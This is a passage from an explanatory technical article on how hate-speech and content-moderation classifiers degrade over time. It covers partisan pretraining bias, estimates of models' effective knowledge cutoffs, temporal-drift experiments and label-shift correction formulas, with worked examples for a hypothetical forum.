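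RoBERTa started with a social score of 2.97, on the authoritarian side, and pretraining on left-wing Reddit posts moved it to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller, though they generally went toward the political leaning of the text. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.90, while news moved them by 0.64 and 0.61.

Feng and colleagues also found that BERT and its relatives were more socially conservative than the GPT models, and suggested that older books in their pretraining text were the reason. That may be true of BERT, but RoBERTa was still on the authoritarian side with a much smaller share of books in its pretraining text. Longpre and colleagues put the share at 24% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa.

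To test the effect of the period, Feng and colleagues divided each collection at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and trained separate models on the two parts. In most cases, the model trained on the later part was further from the centre of the compass. They interpreted this as a sign that the models had picked up growing polarisation. There were exceptions, such as RoBERTa trained on right-wing Reddit posts, which moved left on economics.

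However, the later half was larger in all three Reddit collections. The left-wing collection, for example, had 237,525 posts from before the date and 558,125 from after it. With more text to train on, the later models may have moved further for that reason alone. The researchers also never built classifiers from these halves, so the experiment cannot show that a change of period altered any decision about a post.

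### What this did to the classifiers

They did build classifiers from the undivided collections. They fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on the same labelled hate speech, sorted by the group it targeted. On one of the data's two divisions, F1 was 81.2 for the original, 81.8 for the version trained on left-wing Reddit text and 80.2 for the version trained on right-wing Reddit text. An operator who saw only these scores would hardly notice the difference.

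The table below shows the results by group. Each cell gives the result for the left-wing Reddit version first and the right-wing one second. The overall score appears to be plain accuracy.

| Group | Overall score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 / 88.0 | 80.8 / 76.4 | 87.0 / 87.4 |
| Muslims | 89.9 / 89.3 | 80.9 / 77.8 | 86.5 / 89.4 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 / 88.4 | 81.1 / 77.4 | 85.2 / 85.0 |
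| Women | 87.4 / 86.0 | 79.0 / 74.7 | 78.4 / 79.9 |
| Men | 86.2 / 83.7 | 78.6 / 73.3 | 73.9 / 71.5 |
| White people | 85.1 / 86.9 | 75.6 / 82.1 | 75.9 / 73.0 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The overall scores mostly fit this conclusion, but for hate against men, the model trained on right-wing Reddit posts did worst of the four partisan models and the one trained on right-wing news did best.

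The right-wing model caught slightly more of the hatred of Black people than the left-wing model did, but it scored lower because it raised more false alarms. If 30% of the posts about each group were hateful, as in the dataset overall, the right-wing model wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless posts about Black people, compared with 9% for the left-wing model. For harmless posts about white people, the rates were about 7% for the right-wing model and 10% for the left-wing model. On a forum that removed flagged posts, the choice of pretraining text would therefore partly determine which harmless posts were removed.

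These differences are a few points and have no error margins, so the ranking for any one group could be due to chance. But precision fell in five of the six rows and rose only for white people, which looks less like chance.

A second task was to spot false claims in political news, where the right-wing Reddit version had an F1 of 85.1, compared with 88.4 for the original RoBERTa. The left-leaning models were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with CNN and the *New York Times*, and the right-leaning models did the opposite.

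Feng and colleagues found that combining the partisan models raised F1 on hate speech to 83.6, from 81.8 for the best single model. They did not test a combination of models that share a leaning, and combining classifiers often improves results regardless of political leaning.

### Can a questionnaire measure a model's politics?

The 2017 comparison, unlike the classifier results, depends on the questionnaire, and later work gives reasons to doubt it. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reworded the question that introduces each statement. When they told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its scores moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on economics and from −1.9 to −4.4 on social questions, a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5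 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Feng and colleagues had also tried several wordings and judged their models "moderately stable", but Röttger and colleagues consider those checks inconclusive.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning four chat models on political and neutral datasets. The neutral text shifted the models' scores about as often as the political text did, so a shift after training is not enough to show that a model absorbed the politics of its training text. However, the study adjusted only a small part of each model, which is quite different from continuing RoBERTa's pretraining. Its finding also does not easily explain why left-wing text generally moved Feng and colleagues' models left and right-wing text moved them right. It is a stronger objection to the 2017 comparison, where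 the claim is only that models moved away from the centre.

A score near the centre is also hard to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the questionnaire's scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. Random answers average out at the centre, so a model that scores near it may be moderate or may not be responding to the statements. A model that moves away from the centre after training on more text could have become more consistent rather than more extreme. They also note that the statements have hardly changed since 2001, which makes the questionnaire itself a product of one period.

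Under their formula, someone who ticks boxes at random gets scores with a standard deviation of 2.0 on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. The average shifts that Feng and colleagues reported for news are well below these values, and so is the economic shift for Reddit. The move from 2.97 to −3.03 is far above them.

The questionnaire seems more reliable for showing which way a model leans than how far it leans. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it on the grounds that different political tests agree about the direction. Even in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording.

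Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that models' leanings come from their training text, and they don't rely on the Political Compass. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, they took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, using many wordings. They also estimated the stances in samples of the models' training documents. The models' stances and the documents' stances correlated at 0.88 over eight policy issues. All the pretraining datasets had similar politics, though, so the study shows that models favour the same policies as their text but doesn't test whether different text would have changed them. Feng and colleagues' experiment is still the more direct test of that.

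### Finding out what period a model reflects

RoBERTa's developers published the dates of the news articles in its pretraining data, but many developers give only a single cutoff date, and some give none. Even a correct cutoff date gives little information about how old most of the text is. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff. For a given source, the effective cutoff is the date of the version that the model predicts best.

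One study estimated a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia using 5,000 of the most edited articles, each downloaded as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured how well the model predicted every version and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the cutoff. (Perplexity is the equivalent of pseudo-perplexity for models that read from left to right.) RedPajama, an open model, predicted the versions from mid-2019 best, even though its pretraining text included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023.

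The reason was that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its text were older versions. A web crawl from 2023 picks up many pages that nobody has updated for years, including copies of Wikipedia on other sites. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ in a few characters. Deleting duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. One dataset deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and a model trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

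A newer method uses grammar. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, had models continue phrases like "In 2019 there". For a year in the past the next word tends to be *was* or *were*, and for the present or future it tends to be *is*, *are* or *will*. The first year in which the second group is more probable is the model's implied present. Over 13 models this was off from the end of the pretraining text by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. Four of the 13 show the difference:

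| Model | Pretraining text ends | Year implied by verb tense | Best-fitting Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | Early 2023 | 2022 | Early 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

Calling the last column an error is slightly unfair, because Cheng and colleagues set out to find which version of a source dominates, not when the text stops. An operator needs to know both dates. Llama 3.1 was trained on text from 2023, but what it learned from Wikipedia is closest to how things stood in 2019.

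Asking a chat model for its cutoff is less reliable than testing what it knows about dated events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked many models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the date after which the answers suddenly got worse. This also works on hosted models because it doesn't require access to their probabilities. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021 and OpenAI gives it as mid-2024, but the model's answers got worse after September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse at two points, February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because its developer added a smaller amount of newer text later.

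A stated cutoff date can also be too early. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a documented date of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but an independent estimate of July 2025. It lists no official date for Qwen3.6. If nothing else is available, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as an upper limit, since developers rarely change a model's parameters after release.

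A model that has learned a new fact may still not use it. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on changes they had demonstrably learned. When the question gave no date, 12 of them still answered almost entirely from the old map, possibly because much more text describes it.

The operator can adapt the tense test to a masked model like RoBERTa by putting a blank after "In 2019 there". Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the test only on left-to-right models, so it makes sense to run the adapted version first on the quarterly Twitter models, whose dates are known. The operator can then use the current model and a newer one to compute the pseudo-perplexity of a few thousand forum posts from each year. If the newer model's advantage is steadily larger for more recent posts, the current model's age is the likely cause.

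## Measuring how much accuracy is lost on later posts

A language model that predicts recent posts badly may still classify them well, so the operator also needs to count the filter's own mistakes on labelled posts with known dates. Newer posts may be harder for any filter to classify, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the filter has aged. What a test keeps fixed determines whether it can separate these two explanations.

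### What to keep fixed

The simplest test keeps the classifier fixed and runs it on posts from each later month or year. This measures the accuracy a forum's members would experience. *No Time Like the Present* describes such a test by Florio and colleagues, who trained a BERT model on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Its F1 score fell by 22.7 points over those six months. But the training tweets were only five months older at the last test than at the first, so either the news changed very quickly or the tweets from later months were harder to classify.

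Test periods can differ greatly in difficulty, so a low score on a distant year may not be due to its distance from the training period. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022 without using keywords, and had three people label every tweet. A model trained on labelled tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of 88.4 on the 2022 tweets but only 57.9 on the 2013 ones. GPT-5, which received no training on the task, had a similar gap, scoring 90.6 and 59.9 on the same two years, and its worst year was 2015, at 50.6.

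GPT-5 may also be better at recent Persian than older Persian, so its scores don't measure difficulty alone. But two such different models would be very unlikely to fall by the same 30 points if the training labels were the main cause. Hateful tweets were much rarer in the early years. If the yearly percentages in Bokaei and colleagues' paper are shares of all the hateful tweets, about 18% of the 2013 tweets were hateful, compared with 48% in the peak year. Each yearly score comes from only about 200 test tweets.

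An operator can avoid the problem by keeping the test posts fixed and varying the age of the training posts. Suppose the forum's operator has people label posts from each year from 2018 to 2022 under the current rules. The operator sets aside some of the 2022 posts for testing, then fine-tunes five copies of the same language model, each on the same number of posts from a different year.

| Year of the training posts | Age at the time of the test | F1 on the 2022 test posts |
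|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 years | 70 |
| 2019 | 3 years | 73 |
| 2020 | 2 years | 75 |
| 2021 | 1 year | 78 |
| 2022 | 0 years | 80 |

A straight line through these scores falls by 2.5 points per year of age. Every row uses the same test posts, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. The age of the language model can't explain it either.

The training sets must be equal in size because more examples nearly always help. When Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 on a single year's tweets, its F1 was 63.5, compared with 79.0 when they used all ten years together. They suggest that variety over time made the model more robust. That may be true, but the model was also trained on ten times as many tweets. The share of hateful posts should be equal too, or the comparison will mix the effect of the posts' age with that of label shift.

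The test set also has to be large enough. If it contains 100 hateful posts and the filter catches 80 of them, the standard error of recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, which is larger than the loss over one year in the example. With 1,000 hateful posts and the same recall, it is 1.3 points. Comparing filters on the same posts reduces the noise somewhat, since an unusual post tends to affect all of them.

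A single test year can still be untypical. The most informative design is therefore a full grid, in which the operator trains on every period and tests on every period. Here is part of an invented one for the forum, again in F1 points:

| Trained on | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 71 | 75 |
| 2021 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| 2022 | 80 | 73 | 80 |

In the top row, the 2020 filter's score drops 13 points in a year and then recovers, mostly because 2021 posts were harder to classify. Even a filter trained on 2021 posts gets only 74 on them. Compared with a filter trained on posts from the year being tested, the 2020 filter was 3 points worse after one year and 5 points worse after two. The main expense in making this comparison is labelling enough posts from every year, since computing is cheap for models of this size.

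### Five tasks on Twitter

In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) compared two training sets on the same test tweets for each of five tasks. The "out-of-time" set contains only tweets from before the test period. To make the "in-time" set, they split the test tweets into four parts, added three parts to the older tweets, and randomly reduced the mixture to the size of the out-of-time set. They tested on the fourth part, then repeated this with each of the other parts held out and with three random samples.

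They did this with ten language models: two versions of RoBERTa and eight models trained on tweets, including five from the series by Loureiro and colleagues, with pretraining text ending between 2019 and 2022. The table shows the average loss from training out-of-time, in points of accuracy or F1 depending on the task. The last column gives the share of test-period tweets in the in-time mixture, calculated from the sizes of the sets.

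| Task | Older tweets | Test tweets | Average loss | Test-period share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | September 2013 to 3 March 2015 | 4 to 14 March 2015 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Finding names and sorting them by type | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 | 31% |
| Deciding whether a name refers to a given thing | February 2020 to August 2021 | August to November 2021 | 1.7 | 46% |
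| Topic | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Sentiment | February 2014 to December 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 | 17% |

Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the pattern to how much each task depends on names and events. A reader can usually tell that "@user is making me very upset" is negative without knowing who the user is, but can't tell what kind of thing "Chiefs" refers to without having heard of the team. To check this explanation, they looked for tweets that a model got wrong after out-of-time training and right after in-time training. With ten models and three samples, each tweet could change from wrong to right up to 30 times. In the task of identifying what a name refers to, 44 tweets changed all 30 times, and several of these were about new television series. In hate speech detection, 15 tweets changed every time. No sentiment tweet changed more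 than 19 times.

The losses are harder to compare across tasks because the in-time training sets contained different shares of recent tweets, as the last column of the table shows. Only about one tweet in six was recent for sentiment, compared with almost one in two for name reference. A sentiment model trained entirely on tweets from 2018 might have shown some benefit. In general, the losses are probably smaller than they would have been if the researchers had compared entirely old training sets with entirely new ones.

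The hate-speech figure has a more serious weakness. It comes from 4,372 of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and the test period is eleven days in March 2015, when the cooking show that misled Jin and colleagues' classifiers was airing. The in-time training set therefore contained other tweets from the same few days about the same contestants. Ushio and Camacho-Collados print two hate-speech examples that changed from wrong to right every time, and both are about Kat, one of the contestants. The 4.5 points therefore measure how much it helps to have seen labelled tweets about this programme, and are not a reliable estimate of a hate-speech filter's normal yearly loss.

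Part of the loss came from label shift, because a smaller share of the older tweets were hateful. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados removed tweets from the in-time training sets until the shares matched, the relative gain from in-time training fell from 5.20% to 3.06%. Removing tweets also made the training sets smaller, which may account for some of that drop, so label shift explains at most about two fifths of the original gain. The remaining gain averaged 0.2% for the three large models and 4.3% for the other seven, although it was also close to zero for one of those seven.

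They also tested whether newer pretraining text would solve the problem. If it did, models that had already read tweets from the test period should benefit less from labels from that period. For finding names, the relative gain was slightly smaller for these models than for those that hadn't read such tweets (3.5% against 3.8%), but it was larger for name reference (2.1% against 1.9%) and topic (2.0% against 0.6%). This suggests that newer pretraining text does not solve the problem, as an earlier study by Luu and colleagues had also concluded. It also fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that old labels reduce accuracy far more than old pretraining text does. The researchers could not check this for hate speech or sentiment, because all ten models had pretraining text newer than those test tweets.

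The result for sentiment may not hold in a crisis. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports drops in accuracy of up to 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about elections. These are the largest drops, not averages, and they come from models used without retraining, so they may partly reflect harder posts. Still, they are a reason not to assume that sentiment classifiers never age.

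### Estimating the loss from vocabulary

Alkhalifa and colleagues ran the full grid on three much larger collections. The first contains tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, labelled "support" or "oppose". The second contains tweets on all subjects from 2013 to 2020, labelled "positive" or "negative". The third contains Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018 with either one star or five. Within each collection, every year had the same number of texts and the same share of each label.

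Performance fell most on the gender-equality tweets. BERT, the best model on them, lost more than 10 points when the test tweets were five years newer than the training tweets, and more than 15 when they were five years older. The loss on the general tweets was much smaller in both directions. On book reviews, models trained on old reviews did as well on newer reviews as on those from the training year, or slightly better. Reviewers' vocabulary shrank over the period, so later reviews contained fewer words that were missing from the training data.

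The result for each temporal gap is the average F1 score across all pairs of training and testing years that far apart. For the gender-equality tweets, six pairs have a gap of zero, but only one, training on 2014 and testing on 2019, has a gap of five years. The five-year loss therefore depends on how typical those two years were. The tweets' labels also came from hashtags and emojis rather than from human readers. If opponents took over a hashtag that supporters had once used, the classifier would appear to make more mistakes even if it identified the stance of every tweet correctly.

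For an operator who can't afford labels from several years, the most useful part of the study is an attempt to estimate the loss from unlabelled text. If U is the set of words in the training posts and V the set in the newer posts, the familiarity score is

familiarity = |U ∩ V| / |V − U|,

the number of words in the newer posts that the training posts also contain, divided by the number that they don't. Suppose the forum's posts from 2024 contain 20,000 different words, of which 15,000 occur in the training posts. The score is 15,000 / 5,000 = 3. If only 12,000 of 20,000 words are familiar in 2025, it falls to 1.5.

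Across pairs of years, the familiarity score's correlation with F1 was 0.54 for the gender-equality tweets, 0.49 for the general tweets and 0.58 for the book reviews. Familiarity therefore accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation in F1. The Jaccard coefficient correlated more strongly with F1 for the gender-equality tweets (0.73) and book reviews (0.66), but less strongly for the general tweets (0.29). Alkhalifa and colleagues prefer familiarity because it is more consistent across the three datasets.

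An operator can use such a score to identify which years are likely to be difficult, but not to calculate how many points of accuracy the classifier has lost or to detect concept shift. The score is also of little use for comparing different collections, such as Jin and colleagues' Chinese and Italian data. It is best used to decide when to pay for a new labelled test set.

### Newspaper comments before and during COVID-19

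*No Time Like the Present* uses comments from a period when what people talked about changed suddenly. A large German newspaper supplied 256,173 comments from November 2018 to June 2020, including the 16,850 that its moderators had rejected. The researchers tested classifiers on comments from the last eight months. They used two training sets of equal size, one from before those eight months and the other from the whole 20 months.

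The classifier with comments from the whole period had an F1 of 63.2 and the one with only earlier comments had 59.0. The monthly scores are more informative than this average:

| Test month | Trained on the whole period | Trained on earlier comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 3.8 |
| January 2020 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 1.0 |
| February 2020 | 63.6 | 59.3 | 4.3 |
| March 2020 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 11.7 |
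| April 2020 | 61.7 | 53.2 | 8.5 |
| June 2020 | 57.2 | 47.3 | 9.9 |

The gap between the classifiers was 1 point in January and nearly 12 in March, when the pandemic dominated the news in Germany. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments from March and April, and the lists of new words also include the German terms for lockdown, compulsory masks and panic buying. A classifier trained on comments up to November 2019 had no examples of these words in its training data.

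Between November and June, the older classifier lost 18.2 points and the other lost 12.1. About two thirds of the apparent ageing therefore also occurred in a classifier that was trained partly on comments from those months. Some of this loss must be because the later comments were harder to judge. But only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test period, so it was also partly out of date, and a classifier trained only on recent comments might have lost less. The experiment can't show how much of the 12.1 points is due to each cause.

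The researchers also divided the comments into five four-month blocks, cut each to 5,007 comments, and tested every combination of training and test blocks. Scores fell by as much as 31 points when the test comments were newer than the training comments, but by little or nothing when they were older. The researchers suggest this is because people discussing a new story go on using the words of old ones. The pandemic is another possible explanation, because it fell in the last block. That block was hard to classify, and in tests on newer comments it could be used only for testing, not for training.

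The classifiers in both experiments took only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs in the data as input. Such a classifier can't use a word that was missing from its training comments, whereas a language model can often infer something from the rest of the sentence. The size of the losses may therefore be typical of older filters. But the language model RoBERTa was also pretrained on text from before the pandemic, so "COVID" would have been new to it too.

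### A model for every year of the web

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect of time on language models using three pretraining collections of web pages: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. By one measure of meaning, the text within a single collection changed over time about as much as two different collections differ.

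Some of the change comes from how people gathered the pages. Subjects shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more websites. Text that a detector judged machine-written became much more common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but most of the other trends had begun years earlier.

For each year of each collection, Thomas and colleagues pretrained a separate model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested every model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss of the model from year s on text from year t, the excess loss is

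ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting the loss of the model trained on the test year corrects for how difficult that year's text is, as in the forum's grid above. If the 2015 model had a loss of 3.10 on text from 2022 and the 2022 model had a loss of 3.00, the excess loss would be 0.10.

The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year, and it was larger when an old model was tested on new text than when a new model was tested on old text. A likely reason is that a recent crawl includes many old pages that are still online, such as the outdated Wikipedia copies that Cheng and colleagues found, while a 2015 crawl can't include anything written in 2022.

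The second half of the study is about predicting future accuracy. Thomas and colleagues ran 19 versions of openly available models on 12 sets of test questions with dates, without retraining any of the models. They then tried to predict each year's score from earlier ones. The older the score they used, the larger the prediction error.

| Method of prediction | Average error, next year | Average error, next month |
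|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Most recent score | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

The most recent score was the best single score to forecast from, and more elaborate methods did not improve yearly forecasts much. Monthly scores are noisier, so it helps to combine several. Exponential smoothing does this by setting the new forecast to α times the latest score plus (1 − α) times the previous forecast. If the forum's last forecast was 78, the latest score is 74 and α is 0.5, the forecast for next month is 76.

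The difference was larger on a set of programming problems, where an average of past months was off by 15.5 points and the latest month by 8.5. This remained true with only problems published after each model's training data ended, so the models having seen the old problems does not fully explain it.

These experiments show how to predict a score but don't explain why it changes. The two GPT-5.6 models tested got worse on newer scientific papers and better on newer news articles. The twelve sets cover medicine, patents, court decisions, company reports, software vulnerabilities and similar professional text. The only social-media test is an additional one in an appendix, where two versions of Google's Gemma 3 judged whether Reddit posts, each an image with a title, were true or fake. Recent scores were the best guide in that test too. Both models did considerably better on posts from later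 years, although every post predated the end of their training data by at least four years and each year had equal numbers of true and fake posts. This also suggests that test years differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to a model's age.

Thomas and colleagues also tested how recent the training data should be. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to name the root cause of a software vulnerability, using equal numbers of labelled examples from either the latest year or all previous years. Training on the latest year gave better results on the following year's cases in all 20 combinations of test year and number of examples, by an average of 2.6 points. In pretraining, leaving out text more than five years old usually helped models predict the next year's web pages and medical abstracts, but made no clear difference for scientific papers in general.

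### Where the results agree and where they don't

All these studies found that classifiers usually lose more accuracy as the time between training and test data grows, with book reviews as the main exception. Their results also agree fairly well on which tasks are most affected. Sentiment classifiers lost little accuracy on Alkhalifa and colleagues' general tweets and in Ushio and Camacho-Collados's experiment, whereas classifiers for abuse and for opinions on a live political issue lost more. This supports the idea that a classifier ages when its labels depend on names and current arguments.

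The agreement doesn't extend to how fast accuracy falls. The largest losses in abuse detection coincided with a cooking contest and a pandemic, and the newspaper classifier went from nearly matching its competitor to trailing it by 12 points in two months. A constant loss of 2.5 points per year, as in the forum's example, is a convenient summary of past years, but an operator who used it to predict the next year's loss would overestimate it in a quiet year and greatly underestimate it when a new subject took over.

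The studies also differ on whether models do worse on text written after their training period or before it. Losses were larger on newer text for the newspaper comments and the web collections, but BERT lost more on older tweets about gender equality, and losses on book reviews were also larger for older text. Only the web-collection result corrects for the difficulty of each test year, so it deserves the most trust, but it concerns predicting words, not classifying posts.

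Studies also disagree about which model to choose. Alkhalifa and colleagues found that the model that scored best in its own year generally stayed the best later, and they recommend picking it. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, conclude that the model that scores best at training time is often the least robust afterwards. They trained many kinds of network on all data up to each date and tested them on all other periods. One task was to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. They measured the average squared error, weighted so that rare ratings counted as much as common ones.

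The networks that process a review word by word started with the lowest errors, down to 0.68, and got worse the fastest. A simple network that ignores word order started at about 0.76 and got worse more slowly. On later reviews, the word-by-word networks were still slightly better on average, with an error of about 0.82 compared with about 0.84 for the simple network. The order reversed only for reviews much newer than the training data. Based on Holzinger and Colletti's results, the model that scores best now is therefore the better choice for a filter that the operator retrains every year or two.

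Rankings do change over longer periods. For a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Thomas and colleagues chose among their 19 models by the average of all past scores. This method picked a version of Llama in all 11 years they tried to predict, although a version of Qwen was best in 10 of them. Using only the previous year's scores improved yearly choices across the 12 test sets, but using only the previous month's scores made monthly choices worse. A hard month lowers every model's score, so the latest result is a good guide to how high the next scores will be but a poor guide to which model will be best.

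## Finding out what has changed

Suppose the forum's filter performs worse on posts from 2024 than it did on posts from 2021. The operator could adjust its probabilities, train it on newer posts or correct its old labels, and each remedy suits a different kind of shift. To help choose between them, the operator can label a random sample of new posts and recalculate recall and the false positive rate, and can also have people relabel some old posts under today's rules.

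| | Recall and false positive rate on new posts | Old posts labelled again | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Same as before | Same labels | Adjust the probabilities |
| Vocabulary shift | Usually worse, mainly on posts with new words or subjects | Same labels | Train on newer posts |
| Concept shift | Usually worse | Some labels change | Correct the old labels and retrain |

In the forum's 2024 figures, recall was still 80% and the false positive rate was still 5%. Only precision and F1 had fallen. That pattern points to label shift, which the operator can correct without retraining.

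### Adjusting the probabilities

A filter's probabilities depend partly on how common abuse was in its training posts. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the standard correction in 2002. It multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

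P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) · r(y) / Σₖ P_old(k|x) · r(k), where r(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y).

Suppose a filter was trained on data in which 30% of posts were abusive, but only 10% of the posts it now classifies are. It gives a post a score of 0.60 for abuse. Multiplying each class's score by the ratio of its new share to its old share gives 0.60 × 0.10/0.30 = 0.20 for the abusive class and 0.40 × 0.90/0.70 = 0.514 for the harmless class. The corrected score is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.514) = 0.28. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would flag this post before the correction but not after it.

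The correction doesn't change how the posts are ranked by score, so it can't improve AUC. With two classes, it has the same effect as raising the threshold, here from 0.5 to 0.79. An operator who has already chosen a threshold using recent labelled posts gains nothing more from it.

### Estimating the new share without labels

The formula requires the new share of abusive posts, which the operator may not know. The simplest estimate uses the filter's known error rates. If π is the share of hateful posts, the filter flags a share of recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π), and therefore

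π = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

The forum's filter flagged 6.5% of posts in 2024, so the estimate is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2%, which is correct.

Saerens and colleagues' own method estimates the new share from the probabilities themselves. As *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) explains, the method starts from the training share, corrects every new post's score with the formula above, and takes the average corrected score as the new estimate. It then repeats the correction with that estimate until the estimate settles.

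For example, suppose 30% of the training posts were abusive and the filter gives only two scores, 0.75 and 0.125. If 16% of new posts get the higher score, the average score is 22.5%. Correcting the scores on the assumption that 22.5% of new posts are abusive lowers the average to 18.1%. Repeating the correction lowers it to 15.5%, then 13.8%, and eventually 10%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), Saerens and colleagues found this method more accurate than the estimate from error rates. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes a variant that updates the estimate as posts arrive.

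### How the correction fails

The iterative method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 are abusive. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate, a condition that later papers seldom mention. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the operator should first check the scores against labelled posts from the training period. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number. The 2019 study found that, on a set of images, the average prediction still differed systematically from the true class shares after temperature scaling, and it recommends a version that also corrects this bias.

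Both methods also require P(x|y) to stay the same, and even a small change can distort the estimate when abuse is rare. Suppose harmless parking complaints that mention Dunmore raise the forum filter's false positive rate from 5% to 6%. The filter then flags 7.5% of posts, and the first formula estimates that 3.3% of posts are abusive, when the true share is still 2%.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compare this assumption with the alternative that a given score carries the same probability of abuse as before. On the forum, 64% of flagged posts and 2.3% of the others were hateful in 2021. If those percentages still held in 2024, a flagged share of 6.5% would mean that 6.3% of posts were hateful, about three times the other estimate. Wu and Resnick explain that assuming stable classes exaggerates any change in the scores, while assuming stable probabilities understates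 it. If the filter flagged only 4% of posts, the formula that assumes stable classes would give a negative share of hateful posts.

Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label or the text comes first. A buyer decides whether to recommend a product and then writes the review, which makes stable classes plausible. When readers judge a finished text, stable probabilities are more plausible, though not guaranteed. Hate speech doesn't fit either case neatly, because the writer's hostility comes before the post but the annotator's label comes after it.

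Researchers tried several techniques for estimating the share of toxic comments on news in 2022, using Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and labels for comments from August 2021. The estimates for each platform and week varied by technique, but YouTube consistently had the highest share of toxic comments (12.9%), followed by Twitter (9.4%) and Reddit (7.8%). Such estimates therefore seem safer for comparing platforms than for setting a threshold.

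*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a fix that divides each class into subclasses and lets their shares change separately. This could handle a forum where racist posts become rarer and sexist posts more common, but it can't handle a new subclass, such as attacks on the Larkfield hostel. Its tests used synthetic and remote-sensing data rather than text.

The operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by labelling 500 random new posts. If 2% are hateful, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 2% from 6.3%. The operator can also use these labels to check whether the false positive rate has changed. Measuring recall takes a larger sample, or extra posts with high scores, because only about ten of the 500 would be hateful.

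### New words and names

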